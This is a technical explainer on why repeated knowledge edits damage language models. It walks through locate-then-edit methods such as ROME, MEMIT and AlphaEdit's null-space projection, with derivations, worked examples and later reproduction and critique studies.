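# Junfeng Fang on why repeated knowledge edits damage language models

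## What goes wrong when a language model is edited again and again?

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answers about chosen facts without retraining the model. Retraining a large model every time a country elects a president would be far too expensive, so an editor alters a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, until the model gives the new name. A single edit usually works, but after hundreds or thousands of edits to the same model, its answers about unrelated facts change, earlier edits disappear, and some models end up printing one word over and over.

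One explanation for this is interference between new facts and old ones, proposed by Junfeng Fang, Houcheng Jiang and colleagues (2024) in *AlphaEdit*. Their method keeps each weight change from affecting a sample of the old facts. Fang, of the University of Science and Technology of China and the National University of Singapore, shares first authorship equally with Jiang, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, according to NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* (2025).

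### Facts as keys and values

In knowledge editing, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). A model counts as knowing this fact if it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball".

A language model of the usual kind is a stack of layers that pass along a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer adds two things to that vector: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which handles one token at a time. The feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, produces an intermediate vector k. The second, the output matrix W, turns k into the network's output v:

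Wk = v

Locate-then-edit methods treat W as a lookup table. In principle, the key k represents the subject and relation, and the value v represents the object. The methods change a fact by changing W so that the same key returns a different value. In practice, the two standard methods compute the key from random snippets of text that end in the subject's name and leave out the relation. The key therefore mostly identifies the subject, and the value has to represent the relation as well as the object.

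### Three steps to an edit

The editor begins by choosing which layers to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with a technique they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements, then again with noise added to the subject's tokens, and a third time with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its clean value. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward networks had a much larger effect than attention (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6), which is the main reason for editing W.

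The editor then computes the new value v, the vector that W should return. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the layer's output vector by gradient descent until the model assigns the new object a high probability.

Last, the editor changes W. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method in the same paper, edits one fact at a time in one middle layer and requires the new key to return exactly the new value. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and drops the requirement of an exact match. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats both methods as versions of one objective, preserving old associations while memorizing new ones, and points out that MEMIT's looser requirement allows a direct formula for editing many facts together.

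That formula matters for everything Fang and coauthors argue. Stack the new keys and values as the columns of matrices K₁ and V₁, and those of the facts to preserve as K₀ and V₀. MEMIT looks for the weight change Δ that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. The left term is the error on new facts and the right term is the error on preserved ones. Before the edit W already returns the right values for the preserved keys, so WK₀ = V₀ and the right term shrinks to ‖ΔK₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

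Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ

and therefore

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The factor V₁ − WK₁ is the difference between the target values and the values W currently returns. The inverse shrinks the change along directions where the preserved keys have large components. It does not remove the change there entirely, because the solution minimizes the sum of the errors on old and new facts, which allows some error on old facts if that reduces the error on new ones. MEMIT applies the formula one layer at a time, starting with the lowest (layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J), and recomputes the keys each time because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

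Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so K₀ has to be estimated. Fang and coauthors say they use the keys of 100,000 triples drawn at random from Wikipedia, which makes K₀ a matrix with 100,000 columns. "Triples" seems to be loose wording for samples of text. The ROME paper takes its statistics from a sample of Wikipedia text, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists 100,000 samples from Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, in its MEMIT settings. The formula needs only the product K₀K₀ᵀ, which MEMIT estimates from the sample and multiplies by a weight λ, typically 15,000, to set how much the old facts count against the new. "Preserved knowledge" here therefore means the vectors that a large sample of encyclopedia text produces inside one layer, and a fact whose key resembles nothing in that sample gets little protection.

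### Batches and sequences

Because K₁ can have any number of columns, MEMIT can compute one weight change for many facts together, which is called batch editing. Sequential editing, which some papers call lifelong editing, applies weight changes one after another, each to the already edited model. Experiments can combine the two, so the number of edits can be larger than the number of weight changes. The main AlphaEdit experiment edits 2,000 facts in batches of 100, so it changes the weights only 20 times. An experiment that edits the same facts one at a time also counts as 2,000 edits, but it changes the weights 2,000 times.

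### How researchers score an edit

Researchers mostly test edits on two datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact, from the ROME paper, has 21,919 records built around false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The statements are deliberately false so that the model gives them a low probability at first, and a success has to come from the edit. ZsRE is an older question-answering dataset with items such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?"

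| Metric | CounterFact | ZsRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | How often the new object is more probable than the true one on the edited prompt | How often the new object is the model's top answer on the edited prompt |
| Generalization | The same comparison on paraphrases | The same test on paraphrases |
| Specificity | How often the true object still beats the new one for similar, unedited subjects | Accuracy on an unrelated question |

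CounterFact also comes with a fluency score, which falls when generated text repeats itself, and a consistency score, which compares generated text with a reference text.

CounterFact compares the probabilities a model gives two answers, so a wrecked model that produces noise can still score around 50%, while a healthy unedited GPT-J scores about 16% on efficacy because it usually gives the true answer a higher probability. On ZsRE, a wrecked model scores close to zero. But Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ZsRE's specificity score is a weak test of damage, because its unrelated questions cover such a wide range of facts that they rarely involve anything close to the damaged ones. In their test, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods.

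### Disruption, forgetting and collapse

Papers on editing describe the harm with several terms that differ in meaning. One is knowledge disruption, an unintended change in the model's answers about facts the edit was meant to leave alone. A single edit can cause it. In the ROME paper, the rival method MEND changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, and the edited model then said that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine too.

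Model forgetting is the gradual loss of original facts, or facts from earlier edits, as later edits accumulate. Model collapse is the loss of general ability and coherent text. (The term is also used for a separate problem that occurs when models train on machine-generated data.) Fang and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 XL after a long run of MEMIT edits, one of which changed the location of Lower Assam to Romania. When given the start of a sentence about getting to Lower Assam, the model produced the names of seas and then repeated the word "Marine".

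### The evidence from 2024

The first warning appeared in the 2022 MEMIT paper. After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in a single batch, efficacy was 98.9%, but specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied to the same facts one at a time, scored about 50% on efficacy, generalization and specificity, the level expected from noise. Its decline began at around 32 facts. The two methods differ in more than batching, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

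Three studies in early 2024 looked at the damage directly. All used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by present standards.

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how editing affects skills unrelated to the edited facts. They applied four editors (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and an older method, KN) to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, using facts from ZsRE, and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, summarization and sentiment analysis. Performance fluctuated but trended downward as edits accumulated. In most cases it also fell as batches grew, so batching edits does not fully avoid the damage. KN did the worst, reducing LLaMA-1's performance to nearly zero on every task after one edit.

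In the same paper, Gu and colleagues measured how much ROME changed the weights of GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original size. After 15 edits, the figure was 72.8%. They concluded that the model overfits to the edited facts. That may be right, but the measurements don't show why the skills declined.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tracked the decline in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They chose CounterFact over ZsRE after finding that about 70% of successful ZsRE edits failed when they turned the question into a sentence to complete. They used ROME to make up to 1,000 single-fact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on four random samples of facts, never editing the same subject twice. As the edits accumulated, they checked earlier edits and performance on four language tasks.

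With ROME, the damage came in two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but specificity fell and earlier edits were gradually lost. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, the model lost almost everything at once, including its ability to take further edits. With MEMIT, also applied one fact at a time, roughly a third as many earlier edits were forgotten, and GPT-J broke down only after about 1,400 edits. With both methods, the breakdown coincided with a jump in the distance between the edited weights and the originals.

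For ROME, the jump came from edits to individual facts, which Gupta and colleagues call disabling edits. Even when they made one of these the first edit to a fresh model, the model broke, and its weights moved about 400 times as far as in a normal edit.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for such cases in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. Testing a model on a full set of tasks after every edit would take too long, so they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and counted anything above 1,000 as collapse. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68. A single ROME edit from CounterFact caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2. The standard scores could fail to show any of this damage. After one edit that reassigned an Apple product to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL got a perfect score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged,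 yet its perplexity exceeded 6,000 and its accuracy on a two-choice common-sense test was near chance.

Yang and colleagues then pooled the harmful cases into a hard set of 107 edits and applied them in sequence. For comparison, they did the same with 107 ordinary CounterFact edits. On the hard set, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. On the ordinary set, ROME barely changed Llama 2's perplexity, which went from 37.25 to 37.5. They say that MEMIT also preserved the model's abilities on the ordinary set, but that seems too generous, because perplexity rose to nearly 100 and the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%.

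*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the single-edit collapses to ROME's official code, which mixed two types of key in the same update, and to the unusual vectors that these models produce for the first token of a prompt. This fits the hard cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where the subject was usually one common word at the start of the prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) provided a new version of the code and distinguished these sudden failures from the gradual degradation that its authors still expected from sequential editing.

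So the most dramatic results of 2024 are better evidence of a flaw in one program than of a problem with repeated editing. The MEMIT result is harder to dismiss. Gupta and colleagues took the fact that MEMIT was editing when GPT-J broke and made it the first edit to a fresh copy, which did not break.

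## What do Fang and coauthors say causes the damage, and how does AlphaEdit prevent it?

Fang and colleagues blame objectives like MEMIT's, which add an error on new facts to an error on preserved ones. An editor has to choose how to weight the two. They think editors have given more weight to the error on new facts, and that this causes the rest of the damage.

### From lopsided errors to collapse

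According to Fang and colleagues, earlier methods give more weight to the new-fact error so that edits succeed, and they control the preservation error too loosely. The model therefore overfits to the edits. Its hidden representations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, shift away from where they were before editing. In sequential editing, each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have already shifted, so the shifts accumulate and lead to model forgetting and collapse.

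An edit to one fact can affect another because their keys overlap. The layer multiplies every key by the same matrix W, so adding Δ to W changes the output for any key k by Δk. If Δ changes the output a lot for the key of "Lower Assam", it also changes it somewhat for most keys that point partly in the same direction.

The claim about weights is only partly right for MEMIT. MEMIT usually spreads a total weight of 15,000 over 100,000 sampled keys, so each preserved key has 0.15 times the weight of a new one, and a new fact does outweigh a preserved one. But the preserved keys together have a weight of 15,000, compared with 100 for a batch of 100 new facts. Whether that is too little protection also depends on how much the keys overlap.

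### The projection

The remedy starts from a simple condition. If a weight change satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔK₀ = V₀

and every preserved key still returns its old value. Fang and colleagues say that such a Δ lies in the null space of K₀ (strictly, the left null space, because Δ multiplies K₀ from the left).

K₀ is too wide to work with easily, so they use K₀K₀ᵀ instead. This is a square matrix with one row for each entry of a key, and it has the same null space. If xᵀK₀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by x gives ‖xᵀK₀‖² = 0, so xᵀK₀ = 0.

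The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are a set of perpendicular directions that together span the whole space of keys. Each has an eigenvalue, which equals the sum of the squared components of all the preserved keys along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key has any component there. AlphaEdit collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix Û and forms the projection

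P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps the part that lies along the unused directions and removes the rest. Preserved keys have no part along those directions, so PK₀ = 0, and ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ. The editor can therefore compute any change Δ, multiply it by P, and add the result to W. P depends only on the preserved keys, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

### The full objective

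With the preserved facts protected in this way, Fang and colleagues drop the preservation error from the objective. They minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The left term is the error on the new facts. The middle term is a size penalty, which they add to keep the solution stable. The right term penalizes any change to the outputs for Kₚ, which holds the keys of all facts from earlier edits.

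Write R for V₁ − WK₁. Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once, gives

ΔP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP

and therefore the update that AlphaEdit adds to W:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which comes from the size penalty. Adding it guarantees that the inverse exists, because the other two terms together have no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of the full sum is at least 1.

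For comparison, Fang and colleagues write MEMIT's update for sequential editing as

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit differs from this version by inserting P and replacing K₀K₀ᵀ with I. Both include the history term, which contains the earlier keys.

The projection protects the original facts, and the history term protects earlier edits. The projection is the stronger protection because it is a hard constraint, at least on paper. The history term is one of several errors in a sum, so minimizing the sum can partly undo an old edit to fit a new one. Fang and colleagues object to the same kind of compromise in MEMIT's treatment of original facts. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) argue in *BetaEdit* that the history term also limits how far the weights move in total, which would explain why it helps preserve general ability too.

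### A worked example

Suppose keys have two entries, values have one, and W = (1, 0). W returns 1 for the preserved key, (1, 0), and 0.6 for the edit key, (0.6, 0.8). The edit must raise the edit key's output by 0.8, to 1.4. The table leaves out the size penalty.

| Update | Δ | Output for the preserved key | Output for the edit key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Smallest change that makes the edit | (0.48, 0.64) | 1.48 | 1.4 |
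| Projected | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| MEMIT | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |

The unconstrained update points along the edit key, which overlaps with the preserved key, so the preserved output rises by 0.48. The projection removes the update's first entry and leaves only the second, where the preserved key is zero. The update's second entry then has to be 1, because the edit key's second entry is only 0.8.

MEMIT gets the same answer without a projection, because the update (0, 1) makes both of its errors zero and a sum of squares can't be lower than zero. Apart from the size penalty, the two methods give different results only when no update can satisfy both requirements. This happens when the preserved keys occupy nearly every direction and leave too few for the new ones.

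The closer an edit key is to the preserved key, the larger the projected update must be. For example, the key (0.96, 0.28) is much closer to the preserved key than the original edit key was, and only a part of length 0.28 survives the projection. The update must therefore be (0, 2.86) to produce the same change of 0.8, whereas the unconstrained update would have a length of just 0.8. Because the size penalty discourages large updates, the solution with a penalty weight of 1 produces only 0.06 of the required 0.8. In general, a single edit achieves a fraction c²/(c² + α) of the required change, where c is the length of the surviving part of the key and α is the penalty weight. This fraction is 39% for the original edit key and 7% for this one.

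Real keys don't have length 1, so these percentages don't carry over to a language model. The weight isn't always 1 either. Liu and colleagues set it to 10 and say they are following AlphaEdit.

A second edit shows what the history term does. Suppose the projected update has changed W to (1, 1), and the next edit uses the key (0.96, 0.28) and again needs an increase of 0.8. The update (0, 2.86) would achieve this but raise the output for the earlier edit from 1.4 to 3.69. Adding the history term, still with no size penalty, shrinks the update to (0, 0.31). The earlier edit's output then changes by only 0.25, but the new edit's output rises by just 0.09 instead of 0.8. This example exaggerates the conflict because, in two dimensions, the projection leaves a single direction for all edits to share. A real layer has thousands of directions, though thousands of edits will gradually fill them.

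### Where the proof stops

NUS Computing calls the null space a "safe zone". The proof shows that it is safe for the sampled keys and their combinations in one matrix if the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

The main problem is that the eigenvalues are hardly ever zero in practice. Each key in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 14,336 entries, and 100,000 sampled keys will normally have some component in all 14,336 directions. As Liu and colleagues point out, the true null space then contains only the zero vector, and an exact projection would block every edit. AlphaEdit avoids this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, according to a footnote in the AlphaEdit paper, though Liu and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.02. PK₀ is therefore small but not zero, so each edit slightly changes the output for the preserved keys.

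The leak has an upper limit. If every eigenvalue that survives the cut-off is at most 0.01, then

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 × ‖ΔP‖²

The same limit applies to the sum of many updates, so it loosens as the accumulated weight change grows. Liu and colleagues measured the leak over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 and found that it kept growing, with or without the history term, and was often larger than MEMIT's.

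Although AlphaEdit was built to prevent leaks, it can leak more than MEMIT. This happens in the two-dimensional example if we add a second preserved key, (0, 0.05), whose eigenvalue of 0.0025 falls below the cut-off. AlphaEdit then treats this direction as free. Without the size penalty, it again gives (0, 1), which makes the edit in full but moves the output for the second key by 0.05. MEMIT, with its preservation weight of 15,000, moves that output by less than 0.001, but it achieves only 0.013 of the required 0.8. AlphaEdit therefore still trades old facts against new ones, because its cut-off fully protects only the heavily used directions and leaves the lightly used ones unprotected.

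Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, keeps the projection but puts the preservation error back into the objective, in effect reversing one of AlphaEdit's main steps. It also extends the projection to cover earlier edits, recomputing P about every 1,000 edits because doing so after each one would be slow.

The proof also covers just one matrix, while the method edits several layers in turn (4 to 8 in Llama 3). If the projection were exact and covered every token of a prompt, this would do no harm, because each layer would return its old outputs and the next would receive its old keys. But a small error in layer 4 changes the keys that reach layer 5, where P still protects the directions that the original model used.

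Some new facts also conflict directly with preserved ones, a problem that *AlphaEdit+* (2026) analyzes. Suppose the edit key in the example is (1, 0), the same as the preserved key. The projection reduces it to zero, so AlphaEdit changes nothing and the edit fails. MEMIT, with equal weights on its two errors, moves the shared output halfway to the new value, raising it by 0.4. No method can fully satisfy both facts, because one key can't return two values.

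This is a realistic possibility. An edit changes something the model already says, and the key mostly identifies the subject, so sentences about Michael Jordan in the Wikipedia sample will produce keys close to the one needed to change his sport. But AlphaEdit's edits usually succeed, so real keys must keep enough of their length in the directions that the cut-off leaves open. A similar conflict arises with the history term when two edits concern the same subject. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, and note that CounterFact and ZsRE give each edit a distinct subject, so the standard tests rarely reveal it.

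### Two other diagnoses from the same group

Fang has coauthored two other papers on sequential editing that attribute the damage to other causes. In the earlier one, *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, Houcheng Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) divide the damage into model forgetting (here only of earlier edits) and model failure, roughly what other papers call collapse. They attribute the failure largely to how editing methods compute target values. These methods normally use the current model, which has drifted after many edits, so the targets drift too, and fitting them makes the weights drift further.

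To fix this, they compute every target with the original weights, which they call weights rewinding. This requires storing a copy of only the matrices that the method edits. To reduce forgetting, they restrict each change to the neurons (the individual entries of the key) with the largest activations for the fact being edited. They also check each fact after an edit and repeat the procedure for those whose hidden vector is still too far from its target. The method keeps MEMIT's two-part objective, without a null-space projection, and adds the keys of each finished batch to the preserved ones.

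Jiang and colleagues removed these components one at a time and made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Without rewinding, specificity on Llama 3 fell from 87.7% to 76.6%, and GPT-2 XL's fluency score fell from 623 to 531. But generalization on Llama 3 rose from 78.4% to 91.2%, so rewinding preserves old facts partly by weakening the new ones. Restricting the change to selected neurons had little effect. Without that restriction, generalization fell by at most 2.6 points and specificity improved slightly on all three models, which gives only weak support to the idea that the restriction prevents forgetting.

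AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama 3 was 67.9% in the same kind of test, about 20 points lower, although its generalization was higher at 94.2%. If interference from the weight change were the only cause of damage, a method with no projection should not protect neighboring facts so much better. Drift in the targets looks like a separate cause, which AlphaEdit's proof doesn't address because it takes the target values as given.

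Zherui Li and Jiang contributed equally to the other paper, *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li et al., 2025), which studies a different type of editor, the hypernetwork. A hypernetwork, as in MEND, is a second neural network that learns to produce weight changes, which avoids solving an equation for each fact. Its training examples all come from one fixed model. Editing keeps changing that model, and after about 100 edits the hypernetwork's weight changes no longer suit it.

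Their method, RLEdit, trains the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Each action is a change to the model's weights, based on the new fact and the model's current state. After each change, the reward is higher the better the model gives the new answer and the more closely its answers to unrelated questions match the original model's. A "memory backtracking" term applies the same two tests to a number of recent edits, counting older ones less, and another term penalizes large weight changes. RLEdit updates the hypernetwork only at the end of the sequence, using the total reward, so the hypernetwork learns how its early changes affect later ones.

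RLEdit's backtracking and size penalty have close counterparts in AlphaEdit. Instead of using a projection, RLEdit compares the model's answers before and after editing, which captures effects across all layers but comes with no guarantee. Li and colleagues report satisfactory performance after more than 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each, but that result seems to depend on the setup. When Liu and colleagues used RLEdit to edit Llama 3 one fact at a time, a harsher test than editing in batches, its efficacy on CounterFact was 80% after 300 edits and zero after 5,000.

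## Does the evidence support this explanation?

### The original tests

In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in batches of 100 and compared AlphaEdit with seven other editors on three models. The CounterFact results for MEMIT and AlphaEdit were:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Specificity | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 7.85 | 89.48 | 635.2 |
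| | MEMIT | 65.65 | 51.56 | 437.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 67.88 | 622.5 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.22 | 83.11 | 621.8 |
| | MEMIT | 98.55 | 63.64 | 546.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 75.48 | 618.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.23 | 78.53 | 626.6 |
| | MEMIT | 94.70 | 60.50 | 477.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 66.39 | 597.9 |

MEMIT badly damaged Llama 3, and its efficacy there was not far above the 50% expected from noise. On GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's efficacy was already above 94%, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mainly in specificity and fluency.

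AlphaEdit still did a lot of damage to old facts. Llama 3's specificity fell from 89.48 to 67.88, so the model changed its preferred answer on at least a fifth of the questions about similar subjects. On ZsRE, a weaker test of damage, specificity held steady (31.89 before editing, 32.55 after).

Fang and colleagues report an efficacy gain of 32.85 points over the best baseline on Llama 3. They measured it against RECT, a remedy proposed by Gu and colleagues in 2024 that keeps only the largest relative weight changes in each update. But RECT was not the best baseline on efficacy. It scored 66.05, while plain fine-tuning scored 83.33, which would make the gain 15.57 points. RECT is still a reasonable rival to choose, because fine-tuning cut the fluency score to 234.

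General ability held up better than specificity. On six language tasks, including sentiment classification and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 3 kept its original performance through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the other editing methods, its scores were approaching zero by 2,000 edits.

Fang and colleagues also looked for the shift in hidden representations that their explanation predicts. They ran 1,000 factual prompts through each model before and after 2,000 edits and plotted the hidden vectors in two dimensions. The points from before and after editing largely overlapped for AlphaEdit and separated for the other editors. This fits the explanation, but the plots would look much the same if something else had damaged the models and the shift were a by-product.

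In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues added only the projection to MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE. Editing scores rose by an average of 28.24% and general ability by 42.65%. (The abstract gives the average editing gain as 36.7%.) Because the test changes one component, it is the paper's best evidence that the projection itself helps.

### Longer runs and newer models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code again and matched the original efficacy, generalization and specificity at 2,000 edits. They then kept going to 10,000. Efficacy on CounterFact was:

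| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits. That would not explain why GPT-J recovered, and they leave open the possibility of a measurement error. An error seems likely. The scores average over all the facts edited so far, so even if every failure at 10,000 edits came from the first 5,000 facts, more than 95% of those facts were correct by then. Further edits to a badly damaged model are unlikely to have repaired thousands of earlier ones.

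The evidence of a real decline is better for Llama 3. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports large drops for existing sequential editors, including AlphaEdit, as edits to Llama 3 accumulate.

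Suresh and Hariharan also tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama 3's score started as the best, held until about 5,000 edits, and then dropped sharply to the level of the other three models. The others' scores changed little after any initial drop, but GPT-J and GPT-2 XL never had safety training, so they had little safety behavior to lose.

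The edited models' text is a bigger worry, because AlphaEdit is supposed to keep it coherent. In the reproduction it was incoherent even at 2,000 edits, and Llama 3's consistency score was 3.44 instead of the published 32.40. A fault in the official code's text generator, which can misalign prompts of different lengths, may be partly responsible. The unedited model scored only 3.55 with that generator, and replacing it brought the unedited scores closer to the published ones. The edited models still wrote incoherent text after the replacement, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or the code was responsible.

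Results on newer models were mixed. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 (3B), where efficacy reached 99.80 and specificity fell only four points, but it failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result is probably weak evidence about editing, because the model scored 46.35 on efficacy before any edit, while other unedited models score between 8 and 22. The test setup apparently misread its answers. Gemma-2 worked before editing, but its ZsRE efficacy then fell from 10.85 to 0.43. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalization layer that rescales the feed-forward network's output, so that a weight change no longer has the effect the editor calculated. That would be a problem for locate-then-edit methods in general, with or without a projection.

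### Projection or history term?

AlphaEdit uses both a projection and a history term, so its success could come from either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Labyrinth and the Thread* that the history term matters more, because it makes a sequence of edits equivalent to a single edit containing all the facts.

The proof is short. Let Kₜ and Vₜ be the keys and target values of batch t, Wₜ the weights after that batch, and Dₜ the total weight change so far. Let Aₜ be the matrix that AlphaEdit inverts, which contains the keys of every batch up to t. The one-time edit of all t batches satisfies

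DₜAₜ = Dₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁ + (Vₜ − W₀Kₜ)KₜᵀP

Substituting Aₜ₋₁ = Aₜ − KₜKₜᵀP and rearranging gives

Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁ = (Vₜ − W₀Kₜ − Dₜ₋₁Kₜ)KₜᵀPAₜ⁻¹ = (Vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Kₜ)KₜᵀPAₜ⁻¹

which is AlphaEdit's update for batch t. The argument doesn't depend on what P is. With P replaced by the identity matrix, and MEMIT's preservation term in place of the size penalty, it applies to MEMIT with a history term.

Wang and colleagues edited 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100 on four models and found that MEMIT with a history term scored nearly the same as AlphaEdit. They also tested RECT, which modifies MEMIT's updates. Its efficacy was 99.88 when they corrected its updates to follow the one-time solution and 60.35 when they repeated the one-time method on each batch.

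Fang and colleagues write MEMIT's sequential formula with a history term, but next to these numbers, their MEMIT and RECT scores on Llama 3, both about 66, look like those of editors without one. If both were run without the term, the main table compares AlphaEdit with methods that lacked one of its two protections.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the projection and dropping the history term. Llama 3 began producing strings of brackets and place names. Its score on a sentiment task fell from 0.831 to zero, and its MMLU score fell from 0.562 to 0.014. They then restored two terms that AlphaEdit leaves out because an exact projection would make them zero. One penalizes new changes to the preserved outputs, and the other corrects changes that earlier edits made. With both terms but still no history term, the model scored 0.846 on the sentiment task and 0.548 on MMLU.

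Wang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's stability does not come from its projection. The experiment supports that, but it also supports Fang's diagnosis that edits interfere with old facts. The approximate projection let through small changes to outputs it was meant to preserve, and these added up over many edits until the model collapsed. The history term probably helps by making later updates smaller, so that less gets through the projection.

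Fang and colleagues' gains from adding the projection to other editors don't contradict this, because those editors presumably kept their own preservation terms, while Wang and colleagues' stripped-down version relied on the projection alone.

The hidden-representation plots are weaker evidence for AlphaEdit's projection than they first seemed. When Wang and colleagues corrected RECT and PRUNE to follow the one-time solution, the shift in hidden representations almost disappeared, although neither method uses the projection.

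### Are growing weights the real cause?

Another explanation attributes the damage to the size of the weights. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*, by Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, attributes it to target values that the editor optimizes too far and to continuous growth in the norm (overall size) of the edited weight matrix. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, including all three people who wrote BetaEdit, goes further and treats shifted representations and falling test scores as symptoms, and the way the weights change over successive edits as the root cause.

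They derive upper bounds on the weight norm after t single-fact edits, assuming that keys and residuals (the differences between target and current values) stay below a fixed size:

| Type of update | Maximum growth |
| --- | --- |
| No history term | Proportional to t |
| History term | Proportional to 1 + log t |
| Equivalent to batch editing | Constant |

Without a history term, every update can be as large as the first, so the total can grow linearly. A history term adds a key at each step to the matrix that the editor inverts. The maximum size of the s-th update then shrinks like 1/s, so the total grows at most logarithmically. The batch-equivalent method also subtracts the effect of earlier edits on the new key's output, which keeps the total below a fixed limit.

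Liu and colleagues use a one-entry matrix to show that the bounds are tight. In this example, the preserved key, every edit key and every residual equal 1. After 10,000 edits, the weight has moved by 5,000 without a history term, about 8.8 with a history term, and just under 1 with the batch-equivalent method.

They tested a batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, one fact at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice, which is stricter than the usual CounterFact comparison. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, MMLU accuracy from 72.5% to 70.5%, and locality, their name for specificity, from 11.3% to 8.8%, a loss of more than a fifth. The norms of the edited matrices also kept rising, by 25% in layer 4 and 7% in layer 5, so a constant upper bound doesn't mean the weights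 stop growing.

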